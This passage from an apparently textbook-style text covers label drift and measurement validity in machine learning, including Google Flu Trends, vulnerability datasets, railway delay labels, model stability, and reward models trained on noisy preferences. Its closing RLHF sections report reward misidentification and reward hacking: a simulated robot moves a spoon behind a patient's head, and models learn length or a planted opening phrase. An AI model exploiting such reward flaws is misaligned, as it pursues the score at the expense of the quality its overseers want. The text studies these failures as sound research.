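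The first large error was an underestimate. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that in the spring of 2009, during the first wave of the swine flu pandemic, the model registered only about 3% of the rise in flu-like illness above its seasonal baseline. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that people were searching less than expected for complications such as pneumonia, a group of queries that had made up 42% of the model's search volume. Google rebuilt the model in September 2009 with about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the old list.

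The rebuilt model then overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. For the week of 13 January 2013, it estimated flu-like illness at 10.56% of visits, compared with the CDC's 4.52%, as Google's engineers reported in *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues).

Correlation alone would not have revealed this error, because doubling every estimate leaves the correlation unchanged. Olson and colleagues found that during the 2012–13 season the estimates accounted for 90% of the week-to-week variation in the national figures but overstated the season's excess illness by a factor of 2.68. In the earlier equation for recording errors, $W = \psi + \theta X + \varepsilon$, this overstatement is mainly a change in $\theta$, the scaling factor.

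### Why the search counts rose

In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and colleagues argued that Google's own changes to its search engine were a likely cause. In June 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting additional searches, so someone who looked up flu might click through to a search about flu treatments. In February 2012 it announced that searches for symptoms such as fever and cough would return possible diagnoses, which may have led more people to look up how flu differs from a cold. One illness could therefore produce more searches than before, but the model still assumed the old ratio of searches to illness.

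The evidence for this is circumstantial. Google kept the 45 queries secret, so the researchers used Google Correlate, a public tool for finding searches that rise and fall with a given data series. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold closely followed the errors in Google's estimates, and these are the searches that the new features would have encouraged. The timing of the June 2011 change also fits, since the long run of overestimates began that August. The February 2012 change came too late to explain the estimate for the first week of that January, which was already about 65% too high. Only Google could have run a direct test, which would have shown the suggestions to some users and withheld them from others.

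Copeland and colleagues instead blamed heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 season, which they thought had sent worried but healthy people to the search engine. When the *New York Times* mentioned one of the model's queries in 2008, people immediately searched for it more often. Google had designed its filter for such spikes to handle bursts of a few days, but in 2012–13 the search volume stayed high all season.

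The researchers' follow-up, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014), raises two objections. The first, a strong one, is that the overestimates began more than a year before the coverage that Google blamed. Google had measured errors in percentage points, which made the January 2012 error look small (2.86% against 1.74%) because there was little flu at the time. The second is that the model had done relatively well during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu scare of 2009. This objection is weaker, because Google had fitted the rebuilt model to data that included both scares, and the fitting would have favoured queries that were not thrown off by them.

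Both causes may have contributed. When Google refitted the model to data up to 2012, its estimate for the worst week fell from 10.56% to 8.21%, which removed about two fifths of the error. A version that gave each query its own weight lowered the estimate to 5.82%. Much of the error was therefore avoidable, whichever cause produced it.

### Recalibrating with late official figures

Flu Trends did not use the CDC's figures between updates, even though they were available after a delay. *The Parable of Google Flu* compared three ways of estimating flu in the current week. Google's estimates were off by 0.486 percentage points on average. A forecast that used only the CDC's figures for earlier weeks and the time of year was off by 0.311. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232.

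The combined model also used Google's recent errors. If the estimate was two points too high two weeks ago, it is probably still too high today, and the model can subtract some of that error. The correction works even if no one knows why the searches rose.

Google revised its method in 2013 to dampen media spikes, but the new estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks. Lazer and colleagues found that recalibration reduced the estimates' average error from 0.211 to 0.085. Over 30 weeks of national data, that difference could have been due to chance, but the improvement was clear when they compared individual regions. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, repeated the recalibration with time-stamped official data, which show what was known each week. Their corrected estimates were at least as accurate as the CDC's initial ones. Google had stopped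 publishing its estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance.

### Software flaws that nobody had found yet

Recalibration depends on getting the true label soon, but a flaw in a program can go unnoticed for years. Until someone reports it, a database will list the code as safe or omit it, so the label can change later even though the code stays the same.

Paramitha, Feng and Massacci (2025), in *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog*, studied how changing labels affect models that look for security flaws. Researchers usually take a finished dataset, with every flaw found so far, and split it at random. Suppose a function written in 2010 has a flaw that nobody reported until 2014. A dataset assembled in 2015 marks the function as vulnerable from 2010 onward, so a model meant to use only what people knew in 2012 can learn from the 2014 report.

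To prevent this, they rebuilt four datasets year by year, using the date on which each flaw entered the US National Vulnerability Database. Three covered single projects: the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL and the PDF library Poppler. For each year they trained five models on the flaws published so far and tested them in two ways:

- The hindsight test used held-out examples from the same period as the training data. This is the figure that a research paper would normally report.
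- The forward test used code whose labels appeared in the following twelve months, which is closer to what a company using the model would see.

*Recall* is the share of vulnerable code that a model flags, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. Three of the five models had significantly lower recall in the forward test. For these three, a randomly chosen hindsight recall score had a 70% to 75% chance of being higher than a randomly chosen forward one. No model's precision differed significantly between the two tests.

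Paramitha and colleagues also expected forward scores to improve as the training data grew, but they found a significant upward trend in only one of 40 combinations of model, dataset and measure. They conclude that most of the models were not learning, though the test was too weak to show that. Poppler had new flaws to test on in only five years, and with five points even an unbroken rise would have missed their cut-off for significance.

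The forward test also changes two things at once, because next year's flaws are in different code and have later labels. A smaller experiment separates these effects better. The researchers took code that counted as safe at the time but turned out to be vulnerable a year later, and added it to the hindsight test with its old label. Recall stayed the same for most models, but precision dropped because the models correctly flagged most of this code as vulnerable, and these warnings were scored as false alarms under the old labels.

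A developer might respond to that score by making the model less sensitive, which would be a mistake. The size of the effect is uncertain because the datasets don't include dates for the code, so the researchers had to assume that the code existed before the report.

Undiscovered flaws probably do more harm in training than this study could show. The researchers removed code with such flaws from the training data, whereas a company building a model today would have to include it, labelled as safe. This label noise falls on flaws that people have so far failed to find, so a model trained on it may learn to overlook the same ones.

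### Train delays and a fixed threshold

Yes-or-no labels often come from applying a cut-off to a number. In *Predicting Delayed Train Trajectories on the Dutch Railway Network*, Bao, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026) used records of Dutch passenger trains from 2019 to 2024. For each month and each connection between neighbouring stations, they calculated the share of trains that arrived late by any amount. They counted cancelled trains as late, even those cancelled for planned maintenance, because the records did not separate these from other cancellations. They labelled a connection "significantly delayed" in a given month if its share exceeded 26.29%, the median over the whole period.

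That cut-off splits the six years of data in half, but not the individual months. The share of delayed connections ranged from about 10% in some months to 90% in others. A connection where 30% of trains run late is labelled "delayed" in any month, although it is among the worst tenth of the network in a good month and may be among the better ones in a bad month. A model trained on a good month learns what distinguishes the few delayed connections, but in a bad month it would need to know what distinguishes the few that are not delayed.

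The researchers trained models on one month and tested them on other connections in the same month, then on later months. They scored the models by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on delayed connections and the accuracy on the others, so guessing scores 0.5. The features described the layout of the network, traffic through the stations, recent service on the connection, and the weather. The researchers repeated the tests with a cut-off of 20% and with a seasonal cut-off, set for each month to keep the two classes balanced. Each cell gives the score in the same month, then in later months.

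| Features | Cut-off 26.29% | Cut-off 20% | Seasonal cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network layout | 0.584 → 0.556 | 0.570 → 0.580 | 0.577 → 0.546 |
| Station traffic | 0.606 → 0.570 | 0.624 → 0.618 | 0.613 → 0.562 |
| Recent service | 0.592 → 0.541 | 0.581 → 0.538 | 0.592 → 0.533 |
| Weather | 0.573 → 0.501 | 0.575 → 0.501 | 0.577 → 0.500 |
| All except weather | 0.624 → 0.582 | 0.625 → 0.621 | 0.629 → 0.569 |
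| All | 0.634 → 0.565 | 0.643 → 0.604 | 0.646 → 0.556 |

Weather data improved predictions within a month but made them worse afterwards. With weather as the only input, performance fell to chance under every cut-off. A developer who tested only within the month would have kept the weather data, because the full set of features scored best there.

A likely reason is that soil temperature, the most influential weather feature, varies little across the country within a month but a great deal between months. In January, a cut-off of 5 °C might separate coastal stations from inland ones, and so roughly indicate where trains run late. By July every station is above 5 °C, so the cut-off no longer separates them. Bao and colleagues found significant shifts in the weather features in 85% of month-to-month comparisons, against 7% or less for the other feature groups, though they note that this does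 not prove what caused the loss.

They also blame the fixed median cut-off for part of the decline and recommend absolute, operational thresholds instead. The table only partly supports this. A cut-off of 20% did hold up better, but the median of 26.29% is just as fixed once calculated. The seasonal cut-off removed the swings in class size, but the losses got larger. One possible reason is that a connection with the same share of late trains can then be "delayed" in one month and not in another, so the definition of the label changes as well as the conditions.

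The researchers report that network layout resisted the decline completely in a second set of tests, which split the data by date, but that depends on how the monthly results are combined. For one of the models, the median monthly score rose from 0.580 to 0.611, but the score for all months pooled fell from 0.646 to 0.595.

To see which features the models relied on, the study ranked the features by SHAP, the attribution method mentioned earlier, and compared the rankings of consecutive months. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation averaged 0.83 for recent service, 0.54 for network layout, 0.45 for weather and 0.42 for station traffic. In the worst case, the weather ranking partly reversed from one month to the next. Even if SHAP ranks features correctly, a stable ranking doesn't guarantee stable accuracy. Recent service had by far the most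 stable ranking but lost more accuracy than station traffic, which had the least stable ranking.

As with flu, an old label was a good predictor. Repeating each connection's label from the month before gave a balanced accuracy of 0.81, and repeating the label from the same month a year earlier gave 0.72. The comparison with the trained models is not quite fair, because they also had to predict months much further ahead. But none of their features recorded how late the trains had recently been.

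### A changed world or a changed yardstick

Suppose a model classifies 100 connections correctly, 40 as delayed and 60 as punctual, with a cut-off of 25% late trains. On 20 of the punctual connections, 20% of trains run late. The other 40 are well below that, and the delayed ones are all above 40%. The model's inputs then stay the same, but one of two things happens:

| Change | Late trains on the 20 connections | Cut-off | Their new label | Accuracy |
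|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 20% → 30% | 25% | delayed | 100% → 80% |
| Yardstick | 20% | 25% → 15% | delayed | 100% → 80% |

The model makes the same 20 mistakes in both cases, so precision and recall don't distinguish them either. Accuracy can also stay steady while delays get worse. If lateness on the 20 connections rose to 30% and the operator raised the cut-off to 35%, every label would stay the same even though passengers waited longer.

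The repair depends on what changed. If the trains have got worse, the operator needs new data and perhaps new features that explain why. If only the cut-off has moved, the operator can recalculate the old labels and retrain on the records it already has, provided it kept the share of late trains as well as the label. Merging the renamed heart-rate columns repaired the hospital data in a similar way. For software, researchers need the date of each label so that they can score the same code against what people knew then and what they know now.

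What a label measures can change with people's behaviour, even if nobody redefines it. The CDC's flu figure is a share of doctor visits, so it rises if more people fall ill or if more of the sick see a doctor. Cook and colleagues cite evidence that people sought care for relatively mild illness more readily in the first weeks of the 2009 pandemic. Some of the gap between Google's estimates and the official figures that spring may therefore have come from a change in what the official figures measured. Separating a rise in illness from a rise in care-seeking would require a measure that depends less on who sees a doctor, and even laboratory-confirmed cases depend on who gets tested.

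## Two accurate temperature models that disagree

Health agencies treat the CDC's data on the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness as a measurement of flu, although it is only a stand-in. Scientists increasingly also treat a trained model's output as a measurement of some real-world quantity. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) argues that the usual tests of a model don't justify this, and supports the argument with a small experiment.

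The data come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Air Quality* (2016), which holds 9,358 hourly averages from a device at road level in a polluted Italian city between March 2004 and February 2005. The device had five metal-oxide gas sensors, and the records also include temperature, relative humidity and absolute humidity. Žliobaitė trained two linear regressions to infer the temperature, each from the two humidity readings and the readings of two gas sensors. Model A used the sensors aimed at carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and Model B used the ones aimed at non-methane hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. Žliobaitė trained both models on the first 60% of the hours and tested them on the last 20%, with a gap in between.

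The models did about equally well on three ordinary tests. Their mean squared errors were similar in both periods. Their ranges meant to contain the true temperature 10% to 90% of the time did so about as often as intended. Adding random noise of up to one standard deviation to the inputs raised both models' errors at a similar rate. But the difference between their estimates for the same hour varied systematically with the true temperature.

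Some invented numbers show why such a pattern matters more than random disagreement:

| True temperature | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 15 °C | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 25 °C | 24 | 26 | −2 |

Both models have a mean squared error of 0.67, and they agree on average. But when the air warms from 5 °C to 25 °C, Model A's reading rises by 18 degrees and Model B's by 22. Averaging over more hours would not shrink this disagreement, because it is systematic rather than random.

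### Measurement stability

Žliobaitė calls a measurement *stable* if all acceptable models give equivalent readings of the same observation, in every context where the quantity keeps its meaning:

$$m\big(\phi_m(o),\,c\big)\;\approx\;m'\big(\phi_{m'}(o),\,c\big)\qquad\text{for any two models } m, m' \text{ in } \mathcal M_z \text{ and every } o \text{ and } c$$

Here $z$ is the quantity, such as air temperature, and $\mathcal M_z$ is the set of acceptable models. An observation $o$ is everything the device recorded in an hour, $\phi_m(o)$ is the part of it that model $m$ uses, and $c$ is a context such as a season or a site. The sign $\approx$ allows for a harmless difference of scale, such as that between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

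A robustness test keeps one model and varies its inputs. A stability test keeps the observation and varies the model, so no test of a single model can establish stability. Model A's results alone say nothing about what Model B would read. In practice the check has four steps:

1. Decide which changes leave the quantity the same, for example a new training sample, a different random start or a replacement sensor.
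2. Train several models that differ in these ways, and keep those that pass the usual tests.
3. Apply them all to the same observations, including some from new conditions.
4. Plot the differences between models against the size of the reading, the date and the site, and look for a pattern.

If several models predict about equally well, Žliobaitė would prefer those whose readings agree, even at a modest cost in accuracy.

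The result depends heavily on what step 1 allows to vary. If only the random start may vary, the two temperature regressions pass trivially, because least squares normally has a single solution for given data and inputs. If any subset of sensors is allowed, few measurements would pass. Žliobaitė picked the two subsets for the demonstration, and the definition does not set how close the readings must be. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy. A dozen classifiers trained on the wind-tunnel gas recordings could agree perfectly because they had all learned the same drifting baseline.

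### Could the straight line be to blame?

The evidence comes from one dataset and two linear models, and the dataset is an odd test case because two inputs that both models use, absolute and relative humidity, nearly determine the temperature. Absolute humidity is the amount of water vapour in the air, and relative humidity is that amount as a share of the most that air at that temperature can hold. Dividing absolute humidity by relative humidity gives this maximum, from which the temperature can be calculated.

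The relationship is curved, however. At 50% relative humidity, a cubic metre of air holds about 2.4 grams of water at 0 °C, 4.7 at 10 °C, 8.7 at 20 °C and 15.2 at 30 °C. Warming from 0 to 10 °C therefore adds 2.3 grams, while warming from 20 to 30 °C adds 6.5. A linear model must assign the same number of degrees to every gram, so at a given relative humidity it will tend to overestimate the temperature at both ends of the range and underestimate it in the middle.

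Subtracting one model's reading from the other's cancels any part of this error they share. But each model can also use its two gas sensors to reduce the error, because metal-oxide sensors respond to temperature and humidity as well as to gas. If one pair makes up for the missing curve better than the other, the disagreement will vary with temperature. Misfit could therefore produce this kind of pattern, and so could the sensor drift documented in the repository for these data.

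A property of least squares would help to tell these explanations apart. Within the training data, the slope of a model's predictions against the true values equals $R^2$, the share of the variation that the model accounts for. The slope of the disagreement against true temperature is therefore

$$R^2_A-R^2_B=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}_B-\mathrm{MSE}_A}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error in training and $T$ the true temperature. Two models with equal training errors can't show a straight-line trend there, though they can show a curve. A curve in both periods would point to the linear form, and a trend only in the later period would point to changed conditions. Žliobaitė plots the disagreement for the later period only. A more direct test would give both models the logarithm of the ratio of the two humidity readings, which is almost linear in temperature. The data are public,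 so this test would be cheap to run.

The published code also drops every hour with a missing value in any column, including columns that neither model uses. If one reference instrument was out of service for months, the experiment covers a much shorter period than the dataset does.

Misfit would not contradict Žliobaitė's conclusion, because the definition depends only on whether acceptable models agree, whatever the cause. But it would limit what the example shows about better-specified models. The disagreement equals the difference between the two models' errors, so if it varies with the true temperature, at least one model's error must vary too. Plotting each model's errors against readings from a reference thermometer could have revealed this without comparing the models, so comparison is most useful where no reference exists.

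### Underspecification

The experiment builds on an idea that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues presented in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022). They call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many distinct models that do equally well on held-out data from the same conditions as the training data.

For example, in a standard epidemic model, infected people pass on the disease at a daily rate $\beta$ and recover at a daily rate $\gamma$. Case counts in the first weeks grow at the rate $\beta-\gamma$, so $\beta=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.1$ fit them as well as $\beta=0.6$ and $\gamma=0.4$. But the lower rates lead to a peak with 30% of the population infected at once, and the higher rates to a peak of 6%.

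D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch, in which the rule that best fits the training data is wrong for later use. The regression that gave weight to energy intake was a structural mismatch, because the two-input model was the best one for its training population. In underspecification, both rules fit the training data equally well, and something arbitrary, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights, determines which one the model learns.

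*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) gives an example from speech recognition. Six training runs differed only in their seed. On held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, the collection used in training, their word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On Common Voice, a different collection, they were up to 8.57 points apart. The run with the lowest error on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice, so the usual practice of selecting a run by its held-out error would have picked the worst one for the new speakers.

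### An audit of brain recordings

Researchers can also make arbitrary choices before they give the data to a model. Zhan, Yu and Jia (2026) examined this in *Position* using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They asked whether the connections within the left and right halves of the brain are more or less symmetrical in people with major depression than in healthy people.

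Researchers have to process an EEG signal in several steps before they can analyze it. Zhan and colleagues built 864 defensible procedures from the options for cleaning, filtering, resampling and dividing up the signal. They paired each procedure with 284 ways of calculating how strongly two channels are connected, and ran all 245,376 combinations on two public datasets.

To survive, a combination had to meet two requirements:

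- The difference between patients and healthy people had to be statistically significant within each dataset, after a correction for the number of tests.
- The difference had to have the same direction and relative ordering in both datasets, and to keep them when the researchers repeatedly resampled the participants.

Many combinations gave a significant result in at least one dataset, but only one, about 0.0004% of the total, met both requirements. It was based on squared cross-correlation.

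The 245,376 combinations are all analyses of one question, so the audit did not overturn 245,376 findings. The datasets were small, with 34 patients and 30 healthy people in Malaysia and 24 patients and 29 healthy people in China, and the Malaysian patients were about ten years older on average. A real but modest effect could easily miss significance in one of them. There may also be little effect to find, since earlier meta-analyses of a related asymmetry in depression had found it weak or unreliable. In that case, the audit was right to reject nearly every combination. Running the same audit on a well-established effect would show how often the criterion rejects true findings.

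The number of combinations that looked significant in one dataset is more worrying. A team with only that dataset could have chosen any of them in good faith and published a difference that the other dataset would not support.

### Faithful to the model or true of the world

A feature attribution for Model A may assign importance to the carbon monoxide sensor, but one for Model B can't, because Model B never receives that sensor's reading. Both attributions can be fully faithful to their models, but neither shows that carbon monoxide affects air temperature. Žliobaitė (2025) writes in *AI in Science* that explaining why a model gave an output may do little to show that the measurement is valid.

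*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same choice arises within a single attribution method. SHAP is based on Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the model's expected output when that input is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time. The calculation requires an assumption about the inputs that are still hidden. The *interventional* version draws their values without regard to the known inputs, while the *observational* version draws values that usually accompany the known ones.

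The sodium regression shows the difference. Take a person whose sodium reading and energy intake are both one unit above average, and assume normally distributed inputs. The attributions for the two models from that example are:

| Weights on sodium and energy | Version | Credit to sodium | Credit to energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | interventional | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | observational | 0.48 | 0.32 |
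| 0.67 and 0 | interventional | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.67 and 0 | observational | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The interventional version measures how each model uses its inputs. The observational version gives energy some credit even in the model that ignores it, because energy intake carries information about sodium. Neither version recovers the causal effects, which are 1 for sodium and 0 for energy. "True to the data" therefore means true to the associations in the data. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) makes the more general point that, without further assumptions, we can learn about associations from a model but not about causes.

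Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the purpose. In a test on loan data, they reset applicants' features to the average, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, which makes it more useful to a rejected applicant who wants to know which changes would lower that risk. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking found more of the 40. That suits a biologist looking for genes to test, who cares little about which of several correlated genes one model happened to use.

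*Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) considers cases where many models are equally good. Hancox-Li argues that an explanation meant to describe real patterns in the world should hold up when people reach it in several partly independent ways. Two independent methods that are each wrong 20% of the time are both wrong only 4% of the time. Hancox-Li cites work by Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin on data behind COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending. Among almost equally accurate models, those that relied more on race relied less on criminal history. Finding that race hardly matters in one model is therefore poor evidence that it hardly matters in the data.

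A company could choose, from many equally accurate models, the one with the most presentable explanation. People it refuses are likely to take that explanation as a justification, without knowing that the other models would have produced different reasons.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than the 4% suggests, because models trained on the same records share the faults of those records. For example, every model trained on the Boston hospital's early data might have given item 211 a high score. Disagreement also needs careful interpretation, because *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) warns that different attributions are not conclusive proof that two models work differently.

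Hancox-Li accepts that explaining only the model in use is sometimes enough, for example when engineers check that its calculations behave as expected. Some questions require examining that particular model. To explain why the bank refused the applicant, we have to examine the model it used, because the alternatives played no part in the decision. Similarly, a hospital that wants to know whether its risk score will fail when item 211 goes empty has to examine that score, even if many others would have performed equally well.

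Such an explanation can still leave out what matters to the people affected. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that explaining only the model ignores the setting in which people use it. A lender's model might exclude race but rely on features correlated with it, and an interventional attribution would give race a score of zero. Chen and colleagues note that observational values can expose this indirect dependence. A lender could give the applicant the interventional explanation and give a regulator the observational one, along with the range of explanations from other equally accurate models.

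## Reward models trained on inconsistent human judgments

Developers of language models also treat a trained model's output as a measurement. They cannot measure directly how good an answer is, so they show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a *reward model* to give each answer a score that fits those choices. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

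The outcome here is the quality of an answer, and the recorded label is a judge's choice. Length or flattery can sway the choice without improving the answer. A feature that does this is spurious with respect to quality, even though it influences the label.

### From choices to scores

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, $r$. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two such scores into the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

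$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\ln\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all pairs.

Each answer has one score for all judges. If 70% of them choose A over B, the fitted gap between the two scores is 0.85. The gap is the same whether every judge wavers or 70% firmly want A and 30% firmly want B.

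### How often judges disagree

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from the high fifties to the high seventies. If each person has a fixed preference and departs from it at random, 68% agreement means they depart from it in about one judgment in five, since $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$.

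Annotators also disagree with each other. *Omni-Reward* (2025) discarded 15% of its samples because the annotators could not agree on which output was better. They were a small group of PhD students following written criteria, so a larger and more varied group might well disagree more often.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used software to flag suspicious labels in five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of labels in one dataset, 39.0% in HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dataset of judgments on helpfulness and harmlessness), and 47.8% in SHP. These figures are estimates of label noise, not measurements of disagreement. A label can look suspicious because the judge made a mistake or because the choice is hard to predict from the text.

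Excluding a few careless annotators would probably not solve the problem. In one dataset, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators were inconsistent to different degrees, with no separate group of bad ones. Disagreement also isn't always error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that it can reflect an ambiguous question or a difference in values, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long.

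### Three faults in one example

Suppose every pair contains a better and a worse answer, and the better one is longer in exactly half the pairs. A simple reward model adds one weight to the score of the better answer and another to the score of the longer answer. Careful judges pick the better answer 90% of the time, whatever its length. The table shows the weights the Bradley–Terry formula gives for these judges and for several faulty groups.

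| Judges | Choose the better answer when it is longer | Choose it when it is shorter | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 90% | 2.20 | 0 |
| Careful, then 20% of labels flipped at random | 74% | 74% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Half like detail, half like brevity | 87.5% | 87.5% | 1.95 | 0 |
| 80% like detail, 20% like brevity | 92% | 83% | 2.01 | 0.43 |
| Careful, but 20% of the time just pick the longer answer | 92% | 72% | 1.69 | 0.75 |

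(Judges who like detail choose the better answer 95% of the time when it is longer and 80% when it is shorter. For judges who like brevity, these figures are reversed.)

Randomly flipped judgments halve the weight on quality but give length no weight, so the ranking of answers stays the same. Judges with different standards cancel each other out if the two groups are equal in size. Otherwise, the score reflects the majority's preference. Whether length is then spurious is debatable, because the majority does want detail, but the score will be wrong for users who want brevity. Errors that favour longer answers give length the most weight, and errors that favour flattery would give weight to flattery in the same way.

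Testing the reward model on held-out choices by the same judges would not show that its weight on length is a problem, because the weight helps predict those choices. The weight does damage when reinforcement learning searches for high scores. If each additional step in length adds 0.75, a worse answer that is three steps longer outscores a better one by 2.25 to 1.69. The training pairs may contain hardly any answers that long.

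The example also assumes that the model measures quality without error. If its measure of quality is noisy and longer answers tend to be better, length will get some weight even if the judges make no mistakes, just as energy intake did in the sodium regression.

### Adding errors on purpose

Several studies test these faults in the most direct way, by changing the labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped preference labels at random and found that reward models kept about the same accuracy until roughly 30% of the labels were wrong. Their confidence fell, as the example predicts, and on one dataset this brought it closer to their actual accuracy, shrinking the gap from 0.183 to 0.086.

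*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that random noise in the ratings did more harm than a systematic shift. Under the shift, average accuracy on a standard benchmark stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for clean labels. Systematic error is therefore not always worse than random error. In the numerical example, the effect of an error depends on whether it follows some feature of the answers.

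All these tests measure accuracy on pairs of answers, which can be misleading. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) also trained simulated robots on the learned rewards. They had programmed the true reward, so they could check the robots' behavior against it. In one task, a robot arm feeds a patient. A reward model trained on error-free labels predicted 97.6% of held-out preferences, but the robot trained on that model succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for the true reward. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached from the front. The model had learned to reward a smaller signed distance to the mouth, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the face, so the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head.

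Tien and colleagues then simulated four kinds of imperfect judge, one of which flipped 10% of labels at random. Accuracy on held-out preferences stayed high, but the robots' performance fell sharply. Another judge made most of its errors on close comparisons and mislabelled just under 3% of pairs. With this judge, a larger training set seemed to make the robots perform worse, even though the error rate stayed the same. The simulations of memorised label noise showed the same pattern. The harm was greatest when the inputs also included irrelevant features.

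In the feeding task, the researchers measured how far each learned reward was from the true one. On the movements used in training, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer than the one learned from clean labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the movements the robots later made, the noisy-label reward was farther away (0.164 against 0.130).

Filtering out bad labels works best when the errors are random. Pan and colleagues leave out examples whose labels conflict with those of similar answers. But a habit of picking the longer answer can mislabel similar answers in the same way, so this filter may well keep those errors. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested a different filter in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, using simulated judges whose errors depended on features of what they compared, such as how similar two movements looked. At error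 rates from 10% to 40%, the filter did much worse in some settings than it had with random errors, and methods with no filter did better in most settings. There were exceptions, such as a walking task in which errors tied to differences in joint force were easier to filter out than random ones.

Keeping only the clearest preferences also has risks. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences harmed the reward model, but that training on the strongest ones led it to learn surface patterns. Softer labels, which treat the recorded choice as probable instead of certain, reduced this problem.

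### A phrase planted in the answers

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, planted a spurious feature in HH-RLHF by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They call the phrase sycophantic, though it is more a stock opening than flattery. They left the judges' choices unchanged, so the experiment varies how well a feature predicts those choices, not how consistently people choose.

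If the researchers treated each answer independently, exactly one answer had the phrase in 68% of the training pairs, and it was the preferred answer in 94% of those pairs. The answers' content was a much weaker guide to preference, since a standard reward model could predict only 70.6% of choices in the ordinary data. In the test data, the phrase appeared in 30% of both preferred and rejected answers, so it no longer helped predict which answer was preferred.

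| Reward model | Same dataset, ordinary → planted | Four other datasets, ordinary → planted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% → 59.2% | 59.7% → 53.9% |
| InfoRM (limits the information that reaches the score) | 70.8% → 66.8% | 59.8% → 57.3% |
| Factored | 72.3% → 70.6% | 62.3% → 61.2% |

A model that preferred the answer with the phrase whenever only one answer had it, and otherwise judged as well as before, would have scored about 62%. The standard model scored lower, so it had probably also learned less about the content.

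The factored model splits the language model's internal summary of an answer into two parts. Only the first part is used to compute the score, and a penalty limits how much information it can hold. A second predictor predicts the judges' preferences from the other part, and training alters that part until the predictions fail. A further term makes sure the two parts together still contain the whole summary.

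It isn't obvious why this should work on the planted phrase. The phrase predicts preferences very well and nothing in the training labels marks it as spurious, so the second predictor should push it out of the part meant for spurious features and into the part that feeds the score. The limit on information may be what helps, as it seems to with InfoRM, but researchers can't tell from the accuracy figures alone. They would have to look inside the model, for example with the sparse autoencoders discussed later.

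Yang and colleagues also trained language models on the rewards. On two mathematics benchmarks, final answers were right 74.0% of the time with the factored model, 67.8% with the standard one and 48.0% with InfoRM, although InfoRM had predicted preferences nearly as well as the standard model (66.1% against 67.9%). As with the robots, accuracy on pairs was a poor predictor of performance under optimisation.

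The researchers observed a length bias in the trained models but did not vary its cause. The other reward models tended to give longer mathematical solutions lower scores, whereas the usual complaint about chat reward models is that they favor longer responses. The factored model's scores hardly changed with length.

### Rewritten answers and causal rubrics

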